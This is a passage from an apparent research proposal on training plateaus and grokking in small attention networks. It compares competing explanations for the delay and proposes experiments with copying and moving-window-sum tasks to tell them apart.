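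The model, the optimiser, the learning rate and the initial weight scale stay the same throughout, and every batch contains 256 sequences. The loss covers only the outputs, because otherwise the unpredictable list would make up more of the loss as it got longer. A blank symbol replaces the earlier outputs in the input, so the network can't use one answer to work out the next.

Four lengths, three thresholds and three rules give 36 combinations. With 30 seeds each, that is 1,080 runs of a small network, slightly more than the 960 that Hampton and colleagues trained. Repeating part of the grid at a second learning rate would test whether the results depend on the learning rate.

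Testing every combination of factors matters because one factor can change the effect of another, so a result from one setting may not hold in others. Hampton and colleagues found that rescaling all internal vectors to length 1 greatly sped up grokking in some settings. But without weight decay or normalised output weights, none of the 20 rescaled networks grokked.

The study should record both the first lasting fall in loss and the step after which the loss stays below 0.5. When $b$ alone is informative, the network can lower its loss by reading only $b$, from 2.83 to 1.67 at $m = 9$, so an early drop would show only that it had found one of the two numbers. A loss below 0.5 requires reading both.

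### What each explanation predicts

Comparing copying from a list of 512 numbers with the ordinary moving-window sum on a list of 64 would also separate the explanations especially well. The copying list is eight times as long, but a single token gives the whole answer, whereas in the sum a single token gives no information about the answer.

Which task should be slower depends on the list lengths. There are 2,016 possible pairs among 64 numbers, compared with 512 possible single tokens in the copying task. An even average over the whole list also gives about 0.016 nats of information about each copied number and 0.004 nats about each sum. If the copying list had more than about 2,000 numbers, both comparisons would reverse, and under most of the explanations, copying would be slower.

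The last column of the table describes an extra experiment, in which the network starts with every layer finished except the query-key weights.

| Explanation | Copying from 512 or summing from 64 | Longer list, same rule | More information in one number | Longer rule | Only query-key weights left to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late output-value learning | Sum slower | Longer plateau | Shorter plateau | Little change | No plateau |
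| Dilution by context length | Copying slower | Longer plateau | No change | No change | Shorter, but still grows with the list |
| Joint search for tokens | Sum slower | Longer, especially for sums | Much shorter plateau | No change | Plateau remains for sums |
| Softmax gradients | Copying slower, with softmax only | Longer, with softmax only | No change | No change | Plateau remains, with softmax only |
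| Program length | Sum slower | No change | No change | Longer plateau | No clear prediction |

Dilution predicts that copying takes about 1.9 to 8 times as long as the sum, depending on which of the exponents measured by Zucchet and colleagues applies. If copying turns out faster, dilution can't explain the difference between the tasks, although it could still lengthen the plateau on each.

Under the joint-search explanation, the network gains nothing from finding one number without the other. This explanation would be wrong if making $b$ informative did not change how long the network takes to reach the full solution.

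Late output-value learning and joint search make the same prediction in several columns, so the experiment with finished layers is needed to tell them apart. If a plateau remains when only the query-key weights still have to be learned, late output-value learning can't be the whole cause. The table-completion experiment came close to this test, but it reset the output-value weights along with the rest of the attention layers. Dilution predicts that the plateau will shorten but not disappear. In the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, starting with a finished output weight shortens the plateau from about $1.25\sqrt d\,T$ to about $T$, which still doubles when the context length doubles.

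Gopalani and Hu found the plateau with linear attention too, so softmax gradients could explain only the extra delay that softmax adds. Running the grid with both kinds of attention would test this, since the $1/T$ factor in the softmax gradient should make the gap between their plateaus grow with the length of the list. If softmax lengthens the plateau by the same proportion at 64 numbers as at 512, the $1/T$ factor doesn't explain the extra delay.

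Program length would fail to predict the delay if a longer list made the plateau longer even though the rule stayed the same, or if the random table took no longer to learn than addition. The cellular-automaton results are already evidence against program length, and rerunning those experiments with a fixed number of sequences per batch would remove the main doubt about them.

More than one explanation may be partly right. For instance, context length might matter much more when neither number is informative, as it would if the network had to find both at once.

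### Predicting the delay before training

Ruling out some of these explanations would still leave the main question open. A theory of the delay should predict, before training starts, the length of the plateau from the task and the initial weights. The formula $1/(\lambda^2\varepsilon)$ does this, but only for linear regression with linear attention.

Research on grokking suggests how accurate predictions of the delay might be. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fitted a formula to some training settings and used it to predict grokking times for others. The typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.5, and one in ten was off by at least 2.5. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) forecasts grokking from measurements taken during training. Its formula explains about 54 per cent of the variation, and its forecasts have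 a margin of 6,000 steps either way.

A formula that is accurate in one setting can also fail in another. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), grokking time is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and weight decay. With the measured constant of about 9.6, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 give a grokking time of about 9,600 steps. The formula predicts an infinite time with no weight decay, but Gopalani and Hu's networks learned the moving-window sum without any.

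Researchers could fit any unknown constants in a theory of the plateau to the results for the shorter lists in the proposed test, then use the theory to predict the results for lists of 512. The theory should also predict the copying result without further fitting. Researchers should publish these predictions before running the corresponding experiments.

A further test would compare seeds. Before training begins, one can calculate how strongly the average gradient pushes attention towards the correct tokens for each seed's initial weights. If early signal strength sets the delay, seeds with a stronger push should tend to leave the plateau sooner. Ootani's results suggest a limit to such predictions, because runs with the same initial weights and data sometimes succeeded or failed depending only on rounding. Where runs often fail, a theory may only be able to predict the probability of success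 by a certain step.
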